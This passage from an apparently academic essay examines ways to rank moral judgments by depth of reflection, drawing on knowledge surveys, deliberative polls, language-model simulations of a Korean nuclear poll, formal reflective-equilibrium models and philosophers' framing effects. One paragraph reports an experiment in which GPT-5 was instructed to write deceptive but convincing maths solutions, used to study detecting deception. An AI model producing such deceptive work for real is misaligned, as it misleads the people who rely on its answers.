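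This is the closest existing work to extrapolation along a scale of information, but it lacks the reference judgments that an extrapolation test needs to score its predictions. Getting them would mean teaching the whole British electorate everything on the quiz and holding the referendum again, which nobody can do. The extrapolation is also partly hidden, because some people do get full marks and setting *k* to 1 may therefore look like staying within the data. Where few people in a group score that high, the prediction for the group depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Full marks on six questions are also very far from Althaus's perfect information.

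A quiz score counts every fact equally, so it could have the same problem as a count of arguments, though the problem is probably mild for political facts. Ahlstrom-Vij cites work by Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter showing that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so the choice of questions makes little difference. The sets of facts that different people know must then be roughly nested. People's knowledge of moral arguments may be less nested, because they can read widely on one side of a question and hardly at all on the other.

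### Do well-informed people differ in other ways?

The equation compares people who know more with people who know less. It can predict what Nora would think after learning more only if the difference in knowledge causes the difference in opinion. Suppose curious people follow the news, and their curiosity also makes them sympathetic to animals. They would score well on the quiz and support the ban, and the equation would attribute their support to knowing the facts. Teaching Nora those facts would not make her more curious, so her opinion might not change.

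The usual reply is that researchers hold other differences constant by adding them to the equation, as they did with living in a farming area. Standard models include variables such as age, income, education, religion and party. But the result depends on which variables are included, as Ahlstrom-Vij shows for the referendum.

| Characteristics held constant | Support for remaining at full knowledge | Change from the survey |
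|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| All of these, plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

Adding authoritarian attitudes to the main model halves the estimated effect. Whether the model should include them depends on what causes what. If the attitudes come first and make people both less informed and more likely to vote to leave, the model should hold them constant. If learning about politics makes people less authoritarian, holding the attitudes constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Ahlstrom-Vij leans towards the second view, arguing that an inborn disposition may develop or stay dormant depending on a person's surroundings, and suggests averaging several reasonable models. The change has the same direction in all three. But averaging would not help if every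 model left out the same trait, such as curiosity. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether the attitudes or the political knowledge came first.

Althaus argues instead that being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge as well as facts, and that these take longer to acquire than the few days of a deliberative poll. On this view, the model is supposed to capture some of the traits that set knowledgeable people apart. That is reasonable, but it changes the prediction. The equation would then describe the person Nora might become after years of following politics, rather than Nora with some extra facts. This is closer to Yudkowsky's medium distance and much harder to check.

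Experiments can test the narrower claim about facts. In a 2001 study, Gilens gave some survey respondents specific facts about policies and found that their opinions shifted, although other experiments of this kind have found little change. Researchers could combine the two methods by using a survey to predict how much a group's view of factory farming would change if its members knew more, then teaching the relevant facts to a random half of the group. If the predicted rise was 14 points and the teaching produced a rise of 5, even though people learned the facts, much of the difference between informed and uninformed people would have to come from something else.

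## Deliberative polls as a sequence of stages

A deliberative poll gives people information and time to discuss it, then asks for their opinions again, so nobody has to guess what they would say. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it could consider the issue properly. The standard version has four steps:

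1. The organisers survey a random sample of the population.
2. They give participants briefing material that presents the arguments on each side.
3. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree with each other.
4. Participants answer the original survey again.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the result is hypothetical, because it describes a better-informed public that doesn't exist. But each participant's second answer is a real judgment, and researchers can use it to score a prediction. The order of the stages is also hard to dispute, because the levels are nested. Someone who has finished the discussion has received everything they had after the briefing and more.

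### The Shin-Kori reactors

The standard design has only two surveys, but a South Korean poll in 2017 also surveyed people between the briefing and the discussion. President Moon Jae-in had suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete. After a public outcry, he promised to follow the verdict of a citizens' panel. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes how a committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of those willing to take part. The 471 who completed the process had about a month to study the material, which included a 70-page sourcebook and eleven online lectures. They then met for three days. In each of four sessions, they heard presentations from both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and questioned the two sides.

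*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the information stage and was 59.2% after the discussion. These figures leave out undecided people, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the start. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) gives results for the whole panel before and after the three-day meeting, and we can calculate the earlier whole-panel results from Jang and colleagues' figures.

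| | First survey | After the information stage | After the three-day meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Halt | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Resume, among those choosing a side | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |

Support therefore rose by about 20 points or by about 2, depending on whether the undecided are counted. Jung (2017) reports in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the head of the committee told reporters members had become "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume. That description fits the first row of the table but not the last.

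The 2021 study also tracked individuals over the three days. Of the 362 people who arrived favoring a side, 345 kept it, 11 switched and 6 became unsure. Of the 109 who arrived undecided, 64 chose to resume, 36 chose to halt and 9 stayed undecided. The newly decided split in roughly the same proportions as everyone else, so each side's share of the decided participants hardly changed.

In an extrapolation test, a predictor could therefore be right for 95% of the people who already had a side by repeating their previous answer. It would be harder to predict which side the undecided would take, and always guessing "resume" would be right for 59% of them. But some of them may have picked a side because the government was waiting for a verdict, rather than because the discussion had settled the question for them.

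The fixed answers also hide part of what people thought. In the final vote, 59.5% supported resuming construction, yet 53.2% of the panel wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, suggests that participants saw finishing the reactors as the practical choice because renewable energy could not replace them immediately. The priorities behind their answers seem to have changed little during the meeting. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, compared how participants rated the importance of six factors, including safety and cost, before and after the meeting, and found that only the rating for effects on regional and national industry changed significantly.

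The poll had no control group, and Korean television was broadcasting debates on the reactors at the time. Some of the undecided might have made up their minds even if they had not taken part.

### What control groups show

Two large online polls did have control groups. Stanford researchers ran them with Meta, one in 2022 about virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. They randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the two surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 7,871 people who deliberated and 7,195 who did not.

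They wanted to know whether people changed position relative to one another, which an average can't show. For this they used Kendall's tau, written τ, which compares every possible pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order both times − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

Suppose Nora, her brother and their friend rate a ban on factory farms 3, 5 and 8 out of 10 before a deliberative poll, and 6, 4 and 9 afterward. Nora now rates the ban higher than her brother does, but the other two pairs are in the same order as before, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If all three ratings had gone up by one point, τ would be 1, because the order would be unchanged. A value of 0 means that as many pairs reversed as kept their order. Goyal and colleagues broke ties with a small random number for each person, the same in both surveys.

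| | Median τ, deliberated | Median τ, control | Pairs reversed, deliberated | Pairs reversed, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 poll (71 questions) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| 2023 poll (44 questions) | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

The last two columns follow from the first two, since the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Deliberation increased reordering on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the increase was small compared with the reordering among people who answered the same survey twice without deliberating. A researcher who tried to predict individual ratings would mostly be trying to predict noise, and without a control group might mistake that noise for the effect of reflection.

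Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their views. This is plausible, but τ would also fall if deliberation made people's answers more erratic. A lower τ doesn't show whether anyone moved in a predictable direction, which a predictor would need.

The effect of deliberation on disagreement depended on the question. After deliberation, opinions were more spread out on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, compared with 3% and 2% in the control groups. Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In 2023, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among those who deliberated, and from 8.3% to 8.2% in the control group. This makes it more likely that the Shin-Kori process itself helped undecided people choose a side.

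Neither control group received the briefing, so the comparison gives the combined effect of information and discussion. To separate them, researchers would need a third control group that read the briefing but did not join the discussion.

### Arguments without a group

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a clue about how much the group matters. The experiment used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, and each of 4,088 people talked to one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed a set of these proposals, for about ten minutes on average, while the rest talked about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

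Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the conversations about policy, and there was no such association among people who talked about travel. Ten minutes of information and argument therefore moved average opinion in roughly the same direction as much longer deliberation with other people. This is encouraging for a scale of depth, because two quite different ways of reflecting more led to partly similar changes in opinion.

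The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged. Meeting people from the other party may explain the narrowing, but the polls also lasted longer than the conversations and took place years earlier. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts in opinion can have different causes.

### Six language models in place of the panel

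If models could simulate a deliberative poll, researchers could produce deeper judgments without assembling a panel. Jang and colleagues tested such a simulation on the Shin-Kori poll. They took 498 real records from the first survey, matched to the panel by opinion, sex and age. They used each record to create an agent, a model instructed to answer as that person. The instructions gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors.

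Each agent chose between resuming and halting construction, read a short summary of each side's case, and chose again. The agents then debated in groups of six for three rounds and made a final choice. In a separate run, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, each agent wrote its three statements without seeing what the others wrote.

| Share choosing to resume | Start | After summaries | After debate | After sealed monologue |
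|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

At the start, only Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents were close enough to the real panel that the difference could be due to chance. The models usually identified which of two groups, such as men and women, was more favourable to the reactors, but their estimates of support within each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six models, whereas the real panel's support rose slightly. The debate then shifted support by 18 points in two models, but by only 0.1 points in the real panel.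 All six models ended with a majority for halting construction.

The sealed monologues ended within 9 points of the debates, and within 3 points for four of the models. Much of the movement therefore didn't depend on what other agents wrote. Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only the label identifying who had made it. Depending on the model, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides when the label named the agent itself, compared with 10% to 57% when it named another participant. Because these agents give so much weight to their own previous statements, they are a poor model of people who listen to each other.

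Jang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the models were confused by already knowing the real outcome. They repeated the experiment with a fictional power plant, and no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel. The lack of an "undecided" option doesn't explain the failure either, because the agents' answers still didn't match the panel's when that option was available. But the test was harsh in other ways. The agents read a few sentences for each side instead of a sourcebook and eleven lectures, they heard no experts, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

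Assuming no change in the panel's opinion gives a prediction of 57.0%, about 2 points from the final figure. The closest model was off by 10 points. Any predictor of reflective judgment should have to beat this no-change baseline. The result shows that a simulated debate can't yet supply the reference judgments. But the models had no training on how earlier panels changed their minds, and a predictor with such training might do better.

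### How good a scale the stages make

With only two levels, an extrapolation test is barely possible, because a predictor trained only on first answers has no examples of deliberation changing someone's mind. With three levels, researchers can train on the first two and score on the third, but this is only one step of extrapolation, so they can't measure whether errors grow over more steps. Four or five levels would require surveying people more often, and each extra survey might encourage them to stick to their previous answers.

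The stages also mix several kinds of reflection. The Shin-Kori meeting included new presentations as well as discussion, so a predictor that failed at that step might have mispredicted the effect of the arguments or of other people. Completing a stage also doesn't guarantee that someone reflected much during it. Some participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to speak, especially as they spent part of it agreeing on a question for the experts.

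People at the same stage may also have had different discussions. Goyal and colleagues studied a third poll, in which 617 American students met in 116 groups, and used a language model to rate how strongly each statement supported the proposal under discussion, from 0 to 2. In groups where the average statement was half a point more supportive, opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The association was weaker but still clear among students who had said nothing on the topic. Part of the association may reflect views students had already formed from the briefing. If the discussions caused the rest, the "after discussion" stage partly represents a different level of reflection in each group. Researchers would then have to keep whole groups together when dividing data into training and test sets, and 471 participants would provide far fewer than 471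 independent judgments.

The last thing participants hear may also influence them. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, noticed that many Shin-Kori participants asked for support for people living near reactors, a topic that had hardly come up before the closing presentation against construction. They attribute this to the presentation's timing, but everyone heard the presentations in the same order, so the content alone could explain it.

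Deliberative polls are nevertheless the best existing data for an extrapolation test on reflective judgment. The Shin-Kori panel had a month to deliberate, compared with minutes in the experiments on deliberation time. Deliberative polls also present both sides of an issue, unlike the courses on meat ethics, which assigned reading from only one. They question the same people again after deliberation, which provides the later answers that predictions of enlightened preferences can't be checked against. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run more than 150 of these polls, so researchers could train a predictor on some issues and test it on others.

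The main practical obstacle is getting individual answers. Jang and colleagues could compare their agents only with the panel's totals, because the Korean committee had published individual records only from the first survey. The 2021 study tracked the same people through the meeting, so later individual records do exist.

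## Rounds of revision

Researchers could measure depth of reflection by counting how many times a person has revised their judgments and principles in light of each other. A deliberative poll instead sorts people by the stage of the event they have finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes judgments as expressions of a person's moral outlook and principles as candidate representations of that outlook.

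Nora could complete a round in an evening. She looks for a principle that explains why she eats pigs but not dogs, and settles on not eating the kinds of animals people keep as companions. Then she notices that this also forbids rabbit stew, which she has always thought is fine, so she has to change her mind about rabbits or find another principle. An advantage of counting rounds instead of minutes is that she can't complete a round without reflecting.

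### A formal model of the process

Philosophers have mostly described this back-and-forth in loose terms. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into rules that a computer can follow. Their model has four parts:

- A fixed list of sentences about some topic, along with their negations.
- A fixed set of arguments, which determine which sentences follow from which.
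- The person's commitments, which are the sentences they accept. These can conflict with one another, but never include both a sentence and its negation.
- A theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from them.

The person has three aims, each with a score of at most 1.

| Aim | What raises the score | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Account (A) | The theory's content matches the commitments | 1 − (*D*/*N*)² |
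| Systematicity (S) | A few principles imply many sentences | 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)² |
| Faithfulness (F) | The commitments stay close to the initial ones | 1 − (*L*/*N*)² |

*N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. *D* measures mismatch, adding 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view. The theory has *p* principles and *c* sentences in its content, and *L* is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed.

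These aims can conflict, since a simpler theory often fits fewer commitments. The achievement function therefore combines them, using weights that add up to 1:

*Z* = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F

A round has two steps. The person first keeps their commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest *Z*, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest *Z*. When several options tie for the highest *Z*, the person keeps their current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. When a whole round changes nothing, they have reached a fixed point and stop.

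### Four sentences about trolleys

A small example uses four sentences based on an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson:

- *Judge*: a judge must not frame an innocent person and have them executed, even to save five hostages from rioters.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Bridge*: a bystander must not push someone in front of the trolley to save the five.
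- *Principle*: a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

*Principle* implies that *Judge* and *Bridge* are true and *Switch* is false. Suppose someone initially accepts *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge*, has no view on *Principle*, and weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

In the first step, they choose a theory. *Principle* alone contradicts one commitment and implies one sentence on which they have no view, so *D* is 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. A theory with a single principle has a systematicity of 1. Faithfulness is also 1, because no commitment has changed yet. The total is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.942.

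The second-best theory treats the three verdicts themselves as principles. Its account is better, at 0.994, but it needs three principles to imply four sentences (the fourth is that *Principle* is false). Its systematicity is therefore only 0.75, and its overall score of 0.909 is lower than the winner's.

The person then revises their commitments to fit *Principle* by accepting it and reversing their verdict on *Switch*. Account rises to 1, while faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.938. In the second round, no other theory or set of commitments does better, so they stop.

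| Step | Change | A | S | F | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, theory | Adopts *Principle* | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Round 1, commitments | Accepts *Principle*, rejects *Switch* | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Round 2, theory | None | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Round 2, commitments | None | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

### Why the rounds run out

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. The person changes a theory or a set of commitments only when the change raises *Z*, so they can never return to an earlier state, which would have a lower score. The number of possible states is also finite, so the person eventually reaches one that no available change can improve. With four sentences, for example, there are only 3⁴ = 81 sets of commitments, because the person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence.

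This is a problem for an extrapolation test, which needs reference judgments above the training range. If only rounds that change something count, nobody who starts where the trolley reasoner did can get past level 1. If rounds without changes count too, the levels continue forever, but the judgment stays the same after level 1, so a predictor could get every later level right by repeating the previous answer.

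The ceiling on the number of rounds also tends to be low. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran 576,000 simulation set-ups with lists of six to nine sentences, using the original model and three variants. The original often changed its commitments only once, as in the trolley example. Two of the variants could change the person's attitude to only one sentence per step, so they took significantly longer. They also took longer as the list grew, whereas the original made bigger changes in each step.

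Researchers who wanted many levels could therefore choose a topic with many connected judgments and ask people to change one thing at a time. But the number of rounds would then depend on the size of the topic and how much people could change in each round. Suppose the trolley reasoner can still choose any theory but can change only one commitment per round. They reverse their verdict on *Switch* in the first round and accept *Principle* in the second. They end with the same views for the same reasons, but take two rounds to reach them instead of one.

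People differ from the model in two ways that could give them more rounds. They learn new things, while the model's sentences and arguments stay fixed. The philosopher Manuel Cordes gives the example of the British rule against trying someone twice for the same crime, which began to conflict with people's moral convictions once DNA testing existed. People can also return to views they have abandoned. Nora might give up pork in March, return to it in April and give it up again in May, each time changing her principle to match. A count of revisions would rank her above someone who thought the matter through once and settled it.

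### Rounds completed or rounds left

Two people who have completed the same number of rounds may be at different points in the process. Beisbart and colleagues work through an example with seven sentences, in which the initial commitments fit two rival principles about equally well. In the first round, the simulated person adopts one of these principles, plus an extra one to cover a commitment the first leaves out, then adjusts their commitments to match this theory exactly. They seem to have finished, but in the second round they drop the extra principle and then the commitment it covered.

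This happens because the account formula squares the mismatch. When the theory already fits badly, leaving out one more commitment lowers the account score a lot. When everything else fits, it lowers the score so little that a simpler theory makes up for the loss. After one round, this person and the trolley reasoner each have commitments that match their theory perfectly. The trolley reasoner has reached the fixed point, but this person will change their mind again.

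Another way to measure depth is to count the rounds left before the fixed point, with fewer meaning deeper. Within one person's process, this gives the same order as counting completed rounds, since one number falls as the other rises, but the two measures can disagree between people.

Researchers can only find out how many rounds of revision are left by letting the person continue until they stop. They could then go back and label the earlier judgments, but they couldn't do this for reflection that nobody has finished. Since ties are broken at random, the same person could also sometimes end up at different fixed points, so the number of rounds left may not be determined in advance.

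Someone can also do well on this measure by having few opinions. Suppose someone's only view about the four sentences is that the judge must not frame an innocent person. They can adopt that sentence as their theory and score perfectly on all three aims, so they are at a fixed point before revising anything. *Z* is no better as a measure of depth, because this person scores 1, higher than the trolley reasoner's 0.994.

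A fixed point is also not always the best state available. Suppose a second trolley reasoner has the same three verdicts and the same arguments, but weights of 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Because account now matters more, treating the three verdicts as principles scores 0.946 and beats *Principle*, which scores 0.926. The second reasoner then rejects *Principle*, reaches 0.950 and stops. With the same weights, the first reasoner's final state would score 0.994, but the second reasoner can't reach it without changing theory and commitments together, and the rules allow only one change at a time.

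Such cases were uncommon in Beisbart and colleagues' simulations. When they started the seven-sentence example from 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. When they varied the weights instead, 88% did.

The safest comparisons for a test are therefore between earlier and later rounds of the same person's process. These comparisons produce a partial order, in which each round is ranked only against the same person's other rounds.

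### Expert panels that answer more than once

The best-known procedure for revising answers in rounds is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a set of questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. The organisers may repeat this until the answers stabilise.

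Delphi rounds are easy to count, but they involve a different kind of revision. Experts compare their answers with other people's, and nobody has to state a principle or check it against other judgments. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, and the last expert moves to 50% after seeing the median of 30%. They may have read a reason they had overlooked, or they may simply dislike being the outlier. They may also treat the other four answers as evidence, which can be sensible even without knowing the reasons, but it doesn't mean they have thought further about the question.

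An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning experts to see only the median, only the reasons, or nothing before answering again. If the median alone moved people as far as the reasons did, later rounds would mainly reflect deference or conformity. The group that saw nothing would show how much answers change just because people answer twice. In Goyal and colleagues' control groups, that change was substantial. Stable answers would be ambiguous too, since experts might simply be tired of the questionnaire.

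### Language models that revise their own answers

Language models can repeat a revision far more often than people would tolerate. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares this with reflective equilibrium and finds a similar structure, except that the principles stay fixed. Because only the answers change, a round of Constitutional AI counts as half a round under the definition used here.

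*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of how a model can improve its answers without outside feedback. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model would give all of them, each conditional on the ones before it. A set is coherent if its answers make each other predictable.

In their illustration, someone chooses a sauce for burgers and one for fries. The chance of mayonnaise for both is 30%, and each of four combinations of other sauces has a 17.5% chance. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more likely for fries. But mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair and so the most coherent, and a model that answered each question separately would miss it.

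A model searches for coherent sets of answers by repeatedly picking a question and answering it again while seeing its answers to the other questions. Qiu and colleagues show that debate is a case of this procedure. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and respond to each other, so the only two "questions" are the argument for and the argument against.

The experiment tested the idea on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using sets of 100 school word problems from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, the model kept some of its answers as examples and redid the rest. The experiment ran 100 times for each of four settings.

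| Share of answers redone each round | Accuracy at start | After 40 rounds | Average of each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24.9% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| 55% | 24.9% | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| 35% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| 15% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 34.6% |

Accuracy also rose from roughly 30% to 40% on 200 separate problems, so the gains were not limited to the answers the model was revising. Repeated self-revision can improve answers to questions that have an answer key, but the number of rounds is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Forty rounds added almost 11 points when the model redid most of its answers each round, but only 3 points when it redid few.

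The later rounds weren't reliably better, either. Final accuracy was 7 to 10 points below the average best accuracy. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. Qiu and colleagues infer that most of the gains came in about the first 20 rounds, since the best round was number 20 on average. This is weak evidence, because the average would also be about 20 if the best round were equally likely to be any of the 40. In any case, picking the best round requires an answer key, which researchers don't have for moral questions.

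In early trials, the model sometimes became stuck on a narrow range of coherent but poor answers. The team reduced this by drawing half of the new answers as if the model were still at its starting point. This works much like faithfulness in Beisbart and colleagues' model, which also ties revision to its starting point. Even so, after many rounds the model's text sometimes became unnatural to human readers while still scoring well on automatic tests. Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping early when this happens.

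### Coherent but wrong

An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that making beliefs fit together does not make them true. A conspiracy theorist, for example, can have an answer to everything. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seems only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices. The two trolley reasoners show the problem on a small scale. Both end up with commitments that match their theories exactly, but one says the bystander must not divert the trolley and the other says the bystander may. Both became more coherent, yet at least one is wrong if the question has a right answer.

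The usual reply, which Brophy describes, is to seek a wide equilibrium, because background theories with independent support can expose a bad judgment. Research on framing effects, for example, might give someone a reason to distrust a verdict that depends on how the case is worded. This helps less with the trolley reasoners, who could agree on all the facts.

Qiu and colleagues reply that what a language model finds coherent depends on everything it learned in training, so a false story has to fit with a vast number of other things. In one of their experiments, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of related mathematics problems. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher scores when it judged them one at a time. When the researchers instead measured how much the solutions to related problems helped predict each other, the honest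 ones scored higher. The result may not extend to deception that arises without instructions, but it suggests that coherence can track truth even when the judge can't follow the mathematics.

The reply is less convincing for moral questions. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a worst-case guarantee of accuracy, where accuracy means matching answers from the source that the training data approximates. That source is mostly right about arithmetic, but for the ethics of meat it is what people have written so far. A model that matched it perfectly could still be wrong about what people would endorse after further reflection.

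They also argue that mistaken ideologies nearly always fail because they are incoherent, and cite the conflict between slavery and universal human rights. But someone who noticed that conflict could have resolved it by denying that rights are universal. To be coherent, they had to give up one of the two beliefs, but something other than coherence had to determine which.

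## Expert status

Researchers could rank judgments by who made them, counting the answers of people with no training in a subject as shallow and those of trained people as deep. A university ethicist, for example, may have spent twenty years on questions that someone without training has considered only briefly. For moral questions, the trained people would usually be moral philosophers, with philosophy students and philosophers in other fields somewhere in between. This measure costs little because surveys have already collected many experts' answers, and an experiment could not pay volunteers to reflect for twenty years.

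The argument for using it has three premises:

1. Training in moral philosophy involves a lot of reflection on moral questions.
2. This reflection improves people's judgments.
3. Laypeople who reflected as much would reach the experts' answers.

If all three premises are true, researchers can use experts' answers as the reference judgments for deep reflection. The premise about laypeople is easy to overlook, but without it the experts' answers are evidence only of what experts think.

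### What a job title guarantees

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini quotes a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer that describes a moral expert as someone "familiar with moral concepts and with moral arguments" who has plenty of time to gather information and think. Professional ethicists fit this description better than most people, at least on the questions they work on.

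Other philosophers may not. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which covered 100 questions from all parts of the field. Only 21 of them skipped the question about eating animals or said they were not familiar enough with it, compared with 714 for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. So a professional philosopher probably knows the debate about meat, but is much less certain to know debates on other topics. Someone can also know a debate without having thought much about it, and a logician may have spent less time on the ethics of meat than Nora did in her month of evenings.

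It is also unclear which training counts toward expert status. Whether eating pork is wrong depends partly on what pigs can feel, and a veterinary scientist who studies pain in pigs may have thought about that for longer than any ethicist. The scientist and the ethicist would be incomparable, like Nora and her brother.

### Do experts judge better?

Expertise is clear in chess, where Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calculates that a typical international master would lose to an average club player in about 0.6% of games. Nobody can score moral judgments this way, so Horvath proposes a weaker test: if philosophers were masters at judging cases, they should at least answer very differently from laypeople.

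Philosophers' answers usually don't differ much from laypeople's. In a 2012 study of the Gödel case, 83.9% of philosophers of language and 76.9% of laypeople gave the answer the philosopher Saul Kripke defended, a difference that could be due to chance. Horvath reviews three other comparisons and finds no dramatic differences either. But comparing answers can miss real expertise, because a chess master and a beginner will also agree about an easy position.

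Experts might instead have the more modest advantage of being less influenced by irrelevant details. Philosophers often make this claim when experiments show that the public's judgments depend on such details. Their reply, known as the expertise defence, is that the experiments tested the wrong people.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested it by varying whether the person in the story is "you" or a stranger, which should make no difference. In one story, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free the rest if a visitor kills one of them. The team asked whether the visitor was morally obligated to do it. They also asked philosophers whether a bystander may divert the trolley, and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study.

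| Question | Group | Yes, if it is "you" | Yes, if it is a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the visitor shoot one captive? | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| May the bystander divert the trolley? | Undergraduates (earlier study) | 65% | 90% |
| | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The wording shifted the two groups' answers in opposite directions. Philosophers were 17 points more likely than undergraduates to say that "you" must shoot, and 44 points less likely to say that a stranger must. A researcher studying how training changes this judgment would get opposite answers from the two versions.

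The result may well be a fluke. If the philosophers were split evenly between the versions, 36% was about eleven people and 9% about three. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later ran a much more sensitive test and found no such effect in philosophers or laypeople.

That test was one of five in a large online experiment with moral philosophers and laypeople. Each scenario had two wordings, one that the researchers expected to raise agreement with a moral claim and one that they expected to lower it. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five people, and Carl can divert it with loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five "being saved", and others read that it would result in the fisherman "being killed".

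With all five scenarios combined, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but that difference could be due to chance. The wording clearly affected philosophers in only one scenario, the best-known of the five, which describes the outcomes of a plan to fight a disease as lives saved or lives lost. Even there, they were less affected than laypeople. The shark wording had a significant effect only on laypeople, but the philosophers' advantage on that scenario is less secure, because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

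Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, but that only experiments can show which ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also found substantial framing effects in philosophers, and that the order of cases affected their answers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use experts' answers as an answer key, because the key would change with the wording of the question.

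Rini objects that experiments like the one by Tobia and colleagues are unfair to philosophers because they use famous cases. A layperson has to form a judgment on the spot, while a philosopher may be recalling an old one. Philosophers could also have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else but handle them better, for example by discarding the ones they feel unsure about. Horvath argues that philosophers usually support their verdicts on cases with arguments rather than simply reporting a reaction.

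If Rini and Horvath are right, a quick survey answer is a poor sample of an expert's deep judgment. Researchers could instead ask experts for answers they would defend in print, or take answers from their published work. But published work has its own bias, because a philosopher who agrees with everyone else has less reason to write a paper.

### What philosophers think about meat

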